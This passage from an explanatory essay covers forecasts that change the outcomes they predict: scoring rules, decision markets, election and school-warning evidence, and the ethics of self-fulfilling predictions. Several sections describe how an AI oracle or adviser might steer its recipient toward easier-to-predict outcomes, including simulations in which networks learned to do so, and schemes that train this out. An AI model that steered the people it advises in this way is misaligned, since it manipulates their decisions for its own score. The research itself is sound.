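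This argument applies to every strictly proper scoring rule that is *symmetric*, meaning that the payment doesn't depend on which outcome people want. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule guarantees that someone with a single adviser will always take the option they prefer. Symmetric rules are otherwise attractive, because a company can use one without saying how much it values each possible result.

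Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that allows recipients to react to forecasts in any way. They consider a recipient who takes a hard-to-predict action whenever the adviser is honest, and an easy-to-predict one only when she makes a particular false forecast. If the forecast's error is small enough, the gain in predictability outweighs it. The adviser can then benefit from a false forecast about the action the recipient takes, not only about the one the recipient rejects. Suppose the company runs B only if its forecast is at least 40% and the forecast for A is at most 40%. An adviser who reports 40% for both gives two wrong forecasts but has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for honesty.

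Few real recipients are so perverse, and a company that knows its own decision rule can do better than this theorem suggests. But each way of doing better gives up something that an ordinary scoring rule provides.

### Choosing at random

The company could test every forecast by giving each option some chance of being chosen. It could announce that it will draw lots, with a 90% chance of running the project with the higher forecast and a 10% chance of running the other. This isn't enough by itself. The honest adviser's expected loss would be 0.244, while the adviser who understates A as 20% would have an expected loss of 0.203, because the company will probably never test her lie.

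In 2011 Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a way to repair this. The company divides the adviser's loss by the probability with which it chose the project it ran, a method called *inverse probability weighting*. If it runs the favourite, it divides her loss by 0.9, which barely changes it. If it runs the other project, it divides her loss by 0.1, which multiplies it by ten. Writing d for the probability of choosing A, her expected loss becomes

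d × (loss on A ÷ d) + (1 − d) × (loss on B ÷ (1 − d)) = loss on A + loss on B.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing them. Her expected total penalty is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 if she is honest, and 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275 if she understates A as 20%. Honesty is best for each option separately, as it would be if the company were certain to run both.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the adviser has a positive reason to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two advisers disagree only about an option that the company will certainly not choose, both expect the same payment from any given report. No payment rule can then make each of them strictly prefer reporting her own belief to reporting the other's.

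Random choice also guards against honest mistakes. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster who fits her forecasts to observed results will find the correct conditional forecast the first time she retrains, provided that she has enough data, every action has some chance of being chosen, and the conditional forecast meets the two requirements described earlier. That forecast stays correct, because publishing it changes how often people take each action but not what each action leads to.

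The drawback is that the recipient must sometimes do what she believes is wrong. The company's chance of success falls from 50% to 47.5%. If the hospital withheld extra care from 1 in 100 of the 700 patients, about five more would die, the same number as if it hid 1 forecast in 100 from the doctors. Withholding care less often would save lives but require larger weights. At 1 in 1,000, the hospital would have to multiply the adviser's loss by 1,000 for the rare patient who went without. An adviser who dislikes risk might not accept such a contract, and an AI system trained this way would need a huge number of cases before it learned anything from the rare ones.

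Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest probability that a recipient with a limited budget can afford to give each option. She divides the largest unweighted payment she might owe for that option by her budget. If the largest payment is $100 and her budget is $10,000, each option needs at least a 1% chance. A company choosing among 20 projects could then run its favourite up to 81% of the time. With a budget of $1,000, each project would need at least a 10% chance, which is impossible for 20 projects.

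They doubt that anyone would keep such a promise. In their example, a manager is hiring one of two software developers. If the lottery picks the slower one, she has good reason to ignore the result. An adviser who expects this still has an incentive to steer her choice. An automatic system could commit more credibly than a manager, but it would need to know the exact probability of each choice, which people who act on advice rarely know.

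### Paying for results

The recipient can make the adviser care which option succeeds by paying her in proportion to how well things turn out, for example with a fixed share of the profit, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020. An honest forecast then leads the recipient to choose the option with the best expected result, which also gives the adviser the highest expected pay. No other report can raise her expected pay, because it can at best lead to the same choice. The scheme also doesn't require anyone to choose at random.

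Paying the adviser a share of the profit doesn't give them a reason to report accurate probabilities, however. An adviser who reports 99% for A and 1% for B gets the same decision and the same pay as one who reports 50% and 25%. The company is in effect getting only a recommendation, so it can't rely on the figure when it needs the real probability, for example to decide how much money to keep in reserve.

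Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small reward for accuracy. For example, the adviser might receive 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss).

| Adviser's report | Project the company runs | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% | A | 0.65 |
| A 99%, B 1% | A | 0.60 |
| A 20%, B 25% | B | 0.41 |

The adviser now earns less by exaggerating than by reporting honestly, and least by steering. The payment for accuracy has to be smaller than the difference in value between the options, or the adviser might give up a better result for a more predictable one. The recipient must therefore know roughly how much her options differ in value. If she gets this wrong, the damage is limited, because an adviser with at most 0.2 at stake for accuracy can't gain by steering towards an option that is more than 0.2 worse.

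For a plain success or failure, the recipient doesn't even need to know the difference. She can pay 1 for success and subtract the whole Brier loss. If the chosen option's true chance is q and the adviser reports p, her expected payment is

q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)².

The first term rises with q, so she wants the recipient to choose the best option, and the second term is zero only if she forecasts that option correctly. In intensive care, with survival as success, she expects a score of 0.64 if the hospital gives extra care and 0.01 if it doesn't. Her forecast for the option the recipient rejects still goes untested, so she can say anything about it that doesn't change the choice.

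This remedy depends on a good measure of the result. Profit is easy to measure, but a hospital that paid its adviser for survival alone would give the adviser no reason to consider pain and disability, and a government would have to assign a value to everything an epidemic policy affects. Hudson, who works on the safety of AI systems, doubts that people can write down their values well enough for this, and notes that the scheme can also fail if the outcome changes what the recipient wants or what she can report. Rewarding an AI adviser this way also gives it a goal about what happens in the world, which defeats part of the purpose of an oracle.

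### Scoring only the error

The recipient can instead pay the adviser according to an estimate of her error alone, as the newspaper could for single forecasts. Boeken and colleagues extend the method to conditional forecasts by grouping cases according to the action people took. Suppose that the company runs 20 similar projects of type A, for which the adviser forecast a 50% chance of success, and 11 succeed. The observed rate is 55%, so the squared difference is 0.0025. Some difference would arise by chance even if the forecast were perfect, and the company subtracts an estimate of it:

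0.05² − (0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 19 ≈ −0.011.

The loss can be negative for a single batch, but an honest adviser's average loss over many batches is exactly zero, whichever type of project the company runs. She therefore gains nothing by steering it towards B.

She also loses nothing by understating A if the company then runs only B, because her forecast for B is right and her expected loss is again zero. In intensive care, she would be indifferent between a report that leads to 140 deaths and one that leads to 630. A little random choice gives her a reason to report honestly, because a false forecast for A raises her expected loss if the company sometimes runs A. Unlike inverse probability weighting, this method doesn't require anyone to know the probabilities of the random choice.

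The estimate needs at least two comparable cases for every action that people take, and many more to be informative about a particular adviser. It therefore suits a hospital better than a government deciding whether to close its schools in a new epidemic.

### Two advisers in competition

Hudson's solution keeps the symmetric score and the free choice of the best option, and adds a rival. Two advisers forecast every option, and the recipient pays each of them according to how much better she did than the other. If their forecasts for the chosen option are p₁ and p₂, the first adviser's expected payment is

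(loss of adviser 2) − (loss of adviser 1) = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Both advisers face the same outcome, so the term for its uncertainty, q(1 − q), cancels out. Steering the company towards a predictable project helps the rival exactly as much as it helps the adviser who does it.

The company also needs a rule for choosing a project when the advisers disagree. In Hudson's main version, it judges each project by the more favourable of its two forecasts and runs the project that looks best. Suppose the first adviser is honest and the second gives A only 20%. The company still runs A, because the first adviser gave it 50%, and the second adviser loses 0.09 to the first. If the second adviser instead gives B 60%, the company runs B, and the second adviser loses about 0.12.

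If both advisers understated A, the company would run B, both would be right about B, and neither would earn anything. But either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A, since the company would then run A and her rival's forecast for it would be off by 30 points. The proof extends this reasoning to any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither adviser can gain by changing her report alone. Each adviser expects to earn zero in equilibrium. If the two were keeping the recipient from her best option, one of them could earn more than zero by being honest, so this would not be an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can give advisers a reason to be honest, and concludes that honest advice of this sort is unlikely to arise unless someone designs for it.

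An adviser can get away with small lies about rejected options, but large ones are risky because the rival may profit by getting the recipient to choose the option after all. If B's true chance were 30% and the first adviser claimed it was zero, the second could report 51%. The company would then run B, and the second adviser would be off by 21 points and the first by 30. A recipient who wants strict honesty about several options can choose among them at random, and unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, she can leave out any option she would be unwilling to take.

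Competition also makes it practical to ask about many options, which helps when broad options leave the adviser room to influence the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants without saying what he will order. An adviser could predict that he won't enjoy his meal, which could lead him to order a cheap dish. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this but could produce a thousand options. The diner can instead split the list in half, ask the advisers which half would lead to the better meal, and repeat. Ten rounds are enough for a thousand options, and Hudson proves that this procedure preserves the advisers' incentives.

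Hudson tested the idea in simulation, using the small networks described earlier to forecast the outcomes of eight possible actions. Each action could lead to any of eight outcomes, with probabilities that depended on eight features of the situation. A simulated user with random preferences usually took the action that looked best. When a network learned to steer the user, the user's results stopped improving early. Hudson then trained networks in competition, either against a frozen copy with identical forecasts or in pairs whose forecasts differed slightly because the program randomly switched off parts of the network. With both methods, the forecasts for all actions improved and the user's results kept rising.

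In another experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for influence. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward, as the mathematics predicts, because the two methods change the network in nearly the same way. These experiments confirm the theory where its assumptions roughly hold. They provide little evidence about how a large language model would behave when advising real people, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings with real data.

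The theory's most demanding assumption is that both advisers know the same things. Suppose both know that project B has an 80% chance of success, but only the first knows that A has a 75% chance, while the second believes it is 60%. If both are honest, the company runs B and neither earns anything. If the first adviser instead reports 81% for A, the company runs A. Her forecast is off by 6 points and her rival's by 15, so she expects to earn about 0.019, while the company gets a 75% chance of success instead of 80%. This would stop working if the second adviser learned to distrust such reports, but it shows that although competition removes the reward for predictability, an adviser can still gain by steering the company toward a project she knows more about than her rival. Two copies of the same AI model, given the same documents, nearly meet the assumption. Human experts usually don't, and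 differences in what they know are the main reason for consulting more than one.

None of these schemes deals with an adviser with a stake in the decision itself, such as a consultant whose brother runs project B. Chen and colleagues exclude outside interests from their analysis, and the other proofs also assume that the adviser cares only about the payment.

### Markets that price decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to collect knowledge that is spread among many people. In a *decision market*, people bet on the result of each option, and the decision-maker then compares the prices. The organisers cancel bets on the options she rejects. Hanson later proposed *futarchy*, a form of government based on this idea, in which citizens would choose goals through ordinary politics and markets would choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

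Traders can steer a decision at little cost when bets on the rejected options are cancelled. In the hiring example of Chen and colleagues, the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader knows that the correct figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If she only corrects A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B, the organisers cancel her bet on A, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and she profits from her correction, while her bets against B are cancelled and cost her nothing. Other traders could push B's price back up if they had time, so the danger is greatest just before the market closes.

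Random choice with inverse probability weighting works here too. Chen and colleagues prove that it gives traders the same expected payments as a separate prediction market for each option. But each payout then depends on the probability of the decision, which is awkward for traders used to ordinary contracts. Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) presents a version with tradable contracts and the same expected payoffs. Their *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses decision market scores to train simulated agents with different information to make decisions together.

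Another problem remains even if every trader is honest and too small to move the price. A price conditional on a decision reflects the reasons for making it as well as its effects. Suppose a regulator can take control of troubled banks, half of which are weak and half sound. The regulator knows which are which, but traders don't. She takes control of 90% of the weak banks and 10% of the sound ones.

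| Chance that the bank fails | Weak bank | Sound bank | Average of the two | Correct market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator takes control | 40% | 3% | 21.5% | 36.3% |
| Regulator stays out | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |

Taking control makes both kinds of bank safer and lowers the average risk by 11 points. But judging by the market prices, it appears to more than triple the risk. The prices are correct as forecasts, because banks under the regulator's control fail 36.3% of the time, but most of those banks were already weak. A bank's condition affects both the regulator's decision, because she knows about it, and the outcome. The same kind of hidden common cause spoiled the forecast for extra care.

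In 2025 Hanson and critics of futarchy argued over how serious this problem is. That depends largely on whether the decision-makers know something that the traders don't. If the regulator had no private knowledge, or if the law made her follow the prices without exception, traders would learn nothing about the bank from her decision. The correct prices would then be 21.5% and 32.5%, which would favor taking control. This is a good answer for a futarchy that always follows the market's prices.

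Even a little discretion undoes it. Suppose the regulator follows the market for nine banks in ten and her own knowledge for the tenth, taking control if it is weak and staying out if it is sound. If the market recommends taking control, she stays out only when she knows that a bank is sound. The correct prices are then 5% for staying out and 22.5% for taking control, which favor staying out and so contradict the recommendation. If the market recommends staying out, she takes control only of banks she knows to be weak. The correct prices are then 31% for staying out and 40% for taking control, which agree with the recommendation. The only consistent recommendation is therefore the wrong one, however rarely she uses her discretion.

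A random draw would correct the prices. The regulator could let a coin toss decide for 1 bank in 20, and the organisers could cancel the bets on all the others. Among the banks in the draw, weak and sound ones would be equally likely to come under her control, so traders would have to price only the effect of the decision. If she took control of every bank outside the draw, letting the coin decide for the rest would cause about 3 extra failures per 1,000 banks. Traders' weak incentive might be a bigger obstacle, because the organisers would cancel 19 bets in 20, and few people will do careful research for so small a chance of being paid.

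The regulator could also publish what she knows before trading closes. Traders would then put a weak bank's chance of failure at 40% if she takes control and 60% if she doesn't, and a sound bank's at 3% and 5%. Both pairs of prices would correctly favour taking control. In many decisions, such as choosing a supplier, this is probably the simplest answer. But officially announcing that a bank is weak could start a run on it before the market closes.

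## How much do real forecasts change outcomes, and do people gain?

The response functions so far came from invented examples about banks, strikes and hospital wards. To measure a real one, researchers have to work out what would have happened if people had seen a different forecast, or none. Checking whether the forecast came true isn't enough. If a forecaster predicts an election landslide and it happens, the forecast may have swayed voters, or the forecaster may have just read the polls.

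### Three ways to measure influence

The most direct way to measure a forecast's effect is to choose at random who receives which forecast. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, they had picked these pupils, about 20% of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than those of the others. Psychologists have disputed the size of this effect ever since, but the design is sound, because the forecast was the only systematic difference between the two groups. Random exposure reveals less about whole societies, because an experiment that shows a forecast to a thousand voters can't measure how the same forecast would affect candidates,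 donors and journalists.

When an institution uses a cut-off to decide how to treat people, researchers can compare those just above and just below it, a method called *regression discontinuity*. If a school helps pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 75%, pupils at 74.9% and 75.1% are nearly identical except that only the first group gets help. Comparing them shows the effect of falling below the cut-off for pupils near it, but not what help does for a pupil at 30%.

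Researchers can also compare how outcomes change in places that adopt a forecasting system and in places that don't. If graduation rises from 80% to 85% in schools that adopt a system, and from 82% to 85% in schools that don't, the estimated effect is two percentage points. This includes the effect on everyone in the adopting schools, even people who never saw a forecast. The estimate is accurate only if both sets of schools would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if schools adopt the system because they are in trouble.

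With any of these methods, the forecast may change how people record the outcome without changing the outcome itself. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark that pupil's essays generously. If police send extra patrols to a street where software predicts crime, they will record more crime there even if residents behave as before. Rosenthal and Jacobson avoided part of this problem by using a test instead of teachers' marks.

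### Elections

In a traditional model, people vote if P × B + D is greater than C. P is the chance that their vote decides the election, B is what they gain if their side wins, D is their sense of duty, and C is the time and effort voting takes. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P, so it should keep some people at home.

Forecasters can report a candidate's expected share of the vote or her probability of winning, which is usually much further from 50%. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race as a vote share, a probability, or both. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while those who read the equivalent probability, an 87% chance of winning, expected her to get 64.6% of the vote.

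Participants who saw the 87% figure put the candidate's chance of winning at only about 70% on average. That estimate may be close to right for real elections, because the true errors of polls are often about twice as large as their stated sampling errors, and doubling the assumed error lowers an 87% chance to about 71%. The participants probably reached it by accident, since 38% of the whole sample gave the same number for the candidate's vote share and her chance of winning.

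About 93% of participants said they would vote, whatever they had read, but saying so takes no effort. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds. A vote cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Each player then gained $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both drawn at random. Compared with even odds, a probability 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 1.8% to 5.1%. A probability 40 points away lowered it by 6.9%.

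The researchers detected no effect of the projected vote share, but this is weak evidence that vote shares are harmless. The vote shares ranged only from 40% to 60%, which made the estimate very imprecise, and the estimated effect per percentage point was similar to that of the probability. A probability may discourage people more simply because it moves further from 50%.

Another experiment appears to contradict this one. Researchers randomly told members of a diverse national sample either how many people supported each of three public policies or how likely each policy was to pass. The poll figures changed people's own opinions, but only by putting them off a policy when the figures were low. The probabilities had no effect.

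The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. People learn from a poll what others think, which may give them a reason to reconsider their own view. They learn little about the merits of a policy from a probability, but they can use it to judge whether their vote is likely to matter. Probabilities could therefore change who votes without changing anyone's opinion of the policy.

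Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, which found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. But an exit poll is almost a result, so an ordinary forecast probably has a much smaller effect. Westwood and colleagues also report that telephone messages describing a close race raised turnout among the people they reached. Trials using postcards, including *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), found no effect, though nobody knows how many people read the postcards.

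In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues came closest to testing a forecasting website in use. They built one for the 2022 US governor elections, updated it as new polls appeared, and surveyed 1,327 people in 15 states. Seeing the forecasts heightened people's emotions and slightly increased their intention to take part. The study didn't measure voting, so it doesn't refute the result of the game, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasts always keep people at home.

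Forecasts can also change which candidate people choose, and even the direction of the change varies. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe two natural experiments. In Brazil in 2018, technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out, and these voters moved towards the leading candidates. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where voters could see the polls. They also followed about 1,000 Polish voters through the 2019 election. Those who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, while those who cared more about equality were more likely to switch to a trailing one. When both kinds of voter are common, their switches can cancel out, so vote totals may barely change even if a forecast changed many votes.

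The same is true of turnout. A forecast changes the result only if one side loses a larger share of its voters than the other, and in the voting game, likely winners and likely losers stayed home at about the same rate. Suppose a candidate would get 51% of the vote, and only her supporters see a forecast that she will win. If 3.4% of them stay home, she still wins with 50.1%. If 6.9% do, she loses with 49.2%.

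Westwood and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in 2016. Forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. If she lost those states because overconfident supporters stayed home, the forecasts helped make themselves wrong. But the direct evidence is thin. In surveys since 1952, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may have differed from other people in ways the surveys didn't measure. A game with a $1 fee also can't establish how many people in Michigan would otherwise have voted.

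A forecast may have more effect through one powerful reader than through millions of voters, and experiments on ordinary voters would not detect that effect. Eleven days before the 2016 election, James Comey, the director of the FBI, told Congress he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said his belief that she would win had influenced this decision.

Voters gain some knowledge from forecasts. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* describes an experiment before the 2022 French presidential election in which forecasts of vote shares made people's own predictions more accurate. Whether people gain from staying at home depends on whether the forecast is right. In the game, voting was worth its cost only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, so most players who were discouraged from voting saved money. In a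 real election, a supporter who stays at home because of an overconfident forecast may regret it throughout the winner's four-year term.

### Betting odds

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, the published forecast is a price, so anyone with enough money can move it. Most research measures how well these prices follow events. Tsang and Yang (2026) used individual trades to study three shocks in the 2024 presidential race. The jump in the odds after the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump largely reversed, while the change after the attempt to assassinate Trump lasted. Biden's withdrawal caused heavy trading in both directions but little net change. The reversal after the debate suggests that public odds can overshoot, but the study doesn't test whether voters reacted to the odds.

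Betting odds seem to move other markets. An analyst told Fortune (2024) that Polymarket's odds had affected the dollar, Bitcoin and bank shares that October. This is weak evidence, because the same political news could have moved both the odds and those markets. Fortune also cites a Bloomberg report that unusual bets by 1% of Polymarket's users raised Trump's odds in late October. Changes like this one allow a better test because no news caused them. If the dollar, campaign donations or turnout followed them, the odds themselves would be the likely cause.

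On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight misinterpreted partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that interest rates on American government bonds jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought the forecast was the likely cause, since little else was happening, though traders might have misread the same partial counts on their own. Most voting was already over, so the false forecast could hardly affect the result, and investors who believed it lost money to those who didn't.

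Manipulators can exploit this sensitivity. A LessWrong post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, describes how an unknown firm published an apparently fake poll in 2017 that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. Soon afterwards, Kid Rock said he would take a "hard look" at running. He never ran, but the episode shows how a false forecast could help bring about the contest it describes. Better evidence that public odds have changed an election result would have to separate the effect of the odds from the effect of the news that moves them.

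### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Some institutions publish forecasts in order to prevent the outcomes they predict. From 2012 to 2023 the US state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school, including test scores, family income and race. School counsellors saw the results when pupils entered ninth grade, at about 14. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 pupils.

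| Label | Predicted chance of graduating | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | above 81.5% | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 75.5% to 81.5% | about 6% | 83% |
| High risk | below 75.5% | about 11% | under 70% |

The system ranked pupils well, giving a randomly chosen graduate a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time. But a system can rank pupils well without helping them. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, so the researchers compared 1,888 pupils whose scores were within one point of the boundary between moderate and high risk. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (confidence interval −2 to 11.6). At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 percentage points (−2.7 to 7.1).

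An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. About 7,000 pupils in each year group received the high-risk label, so if the effect were the same for all of them, roughly 340 more would graduate each year. The confidence interval runs from about 140 fewer graduates to 830 more, so the result is compatible with either a useful programme or a useless one. A study would need about four times as many pupils near the boundary to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

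Even a clear difference at the boundary wouldn't prove that pupils as a whole had gained. Suppose counsellors have a fixed number of hours and spend them on high-risk pupils instead of moderate-risk ones. Pupils just below the line then do better and those just above it do worse. Both changes add to the label's measured benefit, although the total number of graduates may be the same. Researchers would have to compare schools with and without the system to measure its effect on that total.

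Two earlier trials did this by assigning schools at random, but they were too short to measure graduation. One covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils for a year. Perdomo and colleagues report that it slightly reduced chronic absence and had no effect on the other outcomes they mention, such as suspensions. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that it also reduced course failures. The other trial followed 41 schools for two years and had similar results.

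A warning could also harm the pupil it is meant to help. The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who thinks her schools probably saw her as high-risk. She credits her success to people who gave her a second chance, and says of labelling pupils this way that "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers gave up on labelled pupils, the forecast would be self-fulfilling. The comparison at the boundary measures the net effect of extra help and lower expectations. It gives no sign that the harm outweighed the help, though it can't rule out a small net loss.

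The system's scores were much too pessimistic. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, the average predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for other pupils. These errors were 45 and 20 points, while the label's estimated effect was under five points. Help prompted by the warnings therefore can't explain most of the error, unless it worked far better for these pupils than for those near the boundary. A school that worked down the list from the lowest score would also have helped white pupils before other pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

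*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools received no firm guidelines for acting on the scores, which may partly explain the small effect. It also notes that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils got. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the help failed or many pupils never received any.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that individual forecasts were needed. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and facts about a pupil's school and district predicted graduation almost as well as the full model. They argue that sending help to struggling schools would have produced at least as many graduates, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would be "much more actionable". They assume that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If it works much better for some pupils,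 and a model could identify them, individual forecasts would be more useful. But the model would then have to predict who benefits from help rather than who will drop out.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Many people whose hearts are restarted after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. Doctors use neurological tests to predict whether these patients will recover. If the prognosis is poor, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative forecasts, uses mortality forecasts of this kind as its main example of self-fulfilling forecasts.

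Hospital records can't show how often the prognosis is wrong. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 patients have a poor prognosis. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 of them, who all die. The other ten stay on life support, and two of them recover. The forecast came true for 98 of the 100, so the test looks 98% accurate. But if the 90 were like the other ten, 18 of them would have recovered with more time, and the test's real accuracy was only 80%. The records would be the same if the ten were the most hopeful cases and fewer than 18 of the 90, perhaps none, would have recovered.

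Choosing at random whose life support to withdraw would be unethical, but researchers can carry out a new test and hide its result from the doctors treating the patient, much as some of the counterfactual oracle's answers are hidden. The result then can't influence treatment, although older tests still can. Researchers can also study hospitals that rarely withdraw life support, where more patients live long enough to prove a forecast wrong. These hospitals may differ in other ways, but their records include what happened to patients who stayed on life support despite a bad prognosis.

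Whether withdrawing treatment leaves patients better off depends partly on who would have woken up, which no one can observe once treatment stops. Withdrawal spares some patients weeks of treatment that they wouldn't have wanted and that couldn't have helped them, but it is fatal for anyone who would have woken up. Waiting longer before deciding gives more of these patients time to wake and prolongs treatment for the rest.

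Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with forecasts of which patients will soon return to hospital. A forecast of high risk can prompt a follow-up that keeps the patient well, so the forecast turns out wrong and the patient benefits. But if the hospital later retrains its model on the new records, the patients it helped will look as if they were never at risk, and the model may stop flagging others like them.

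### The Ebola projection of 2014

According to a widely reported projection, the West African Ebola epidemic might reach 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further efforts to stop it. It ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The LessWrong post on real-life examples quotes a later account describing the projection as a "call to arms" that helped bring about the international response.

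If so, it was one of the most useful self-defeating forecasts ever published. But there was only one epidemic, so its course can't be compared with what would have happened without the forecast. Governments were also reacting to the deaths and to the fear that the disease would spread abroad, and they might have acted without the projection. The figure may have been too high even if no further aid had come, because people avoid infection on their own when their neighbours start dying. The people of West Africa clearly gained from the response, but how much of that gain they owed to the forecast is unknown.

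### Can a true forecast be at fault?

Some philosophers argue that a self-fulfilling forecast can deserve criticism even though it is right, and not only for the harm it does. Their first objection is that people treat an outcome as fixed when they help to determine it. For example, a bank that charges a borrower more because he seems likely to default treats his risk as a fact about him, although the interest rate it sets affects that risk. When he defaults, nobody feels responsible, because the analyst says she only made the forecast and the loan officer says he only relied on it.

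The forecast's success then hides the mistake. Suppose a software fault makes a city's crime forecasts random. One police captain sends extra patrols wherever the software predicts crime. Her officers record more crime there, so the forecasts seem to work. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult patrols fairly among her officers, without changing how many go to each area. She soon notices that the predicted areas have no more crime than others, and reports the fault. Both captains checked the forecasts against the results, but only the second could discover the fault that way. The first captain will probably trust the software more next year, and if its designers add her records to their data, future forecasts will repeat the error.

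This can happen in intensive care even when doctors are careful and well-intentioned. They know that a poor prognosis may lead them to withdraw life support, and they don't want the patient to die. Yet if every patient with a certain test result dies after withdrawal, those deaths give doctors no reason to trust the test more.

This argument shows that a record of true forecasts may be worthless as evidence, but not that every self-fulfilling forecast is bad. If a newspaper's correct forecast of a 10% chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm, its readers have little reason to complain. Even so, the bank's survival wouldn't prove that the newspaper understands banks.

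Self-defeating forecasts seem to be the opposite case, because a warning can succeed by averting the disaster it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues accordingly say that Wisconsin's high-risk labels ought to be "self-negating". The philosophers add that the errors of such forecasts are at least visible, which gives people a reason to investigate. But the cause of the error may be unclear. After an epidemic that didn't happen, an effective warning looks exactly like a false alarm. A government that concludes it was a false alarm may ignore the next warning. If it instead assumes that every failed warning worked, it can never discover that its forecaster is incompetent. Wisconsin could have made this second mistake, because its model's scores were too pessimistic and the state could have taken the errors as evidence of a successful programme.

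Fybish and Susnjak describe a related dispute over whether forecasters should use their influence to bring about good results or try to correct for it so that their forecasts stay accurate. Khosrowi, whose work they summarise, finds both approaches unsatisfactory. Forecasters who aim for good results may let their values distort the figures and lose the public's trust, while those who only correct for their influence may miss the chance to prevent harm.

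Part of this conflict disappears if the forecaster states her assumptions. The forecast "There will be 1.4 million cases" was false, and a forecaster who said it only to frighten governments would have been lying. With the condition "if nobody does more" added, it gave governments the same reason to act and could have been true even if their action prevented those cases. But once people act on a conditional warning, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so its accuracy has to be judged from cases where people didn't act or from the forecaster's record on similar questions.

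## How should a system that gives advice be tested?

Suppose a school district has 1,000 pupils of two types. Of the 500 type A pupils, 60% graduate if the district leaves them alone, and 80% graduate if a counsellor contacts them and offers help (outreach). Of the 500 type B pupils, 90% graduate either way. A model trained on records from before the district offered any outreach gives type A pupils a 40% risk of dropping out and type B pupils a 10% risk. Both figures are correct for pupils who get no outreach. The district then uses the model to offer outreach to the type A pupils, and 100 more of them graduate. But because only 20% of type A pupils now drop out, the model seems to have predicted twice their actual risk.

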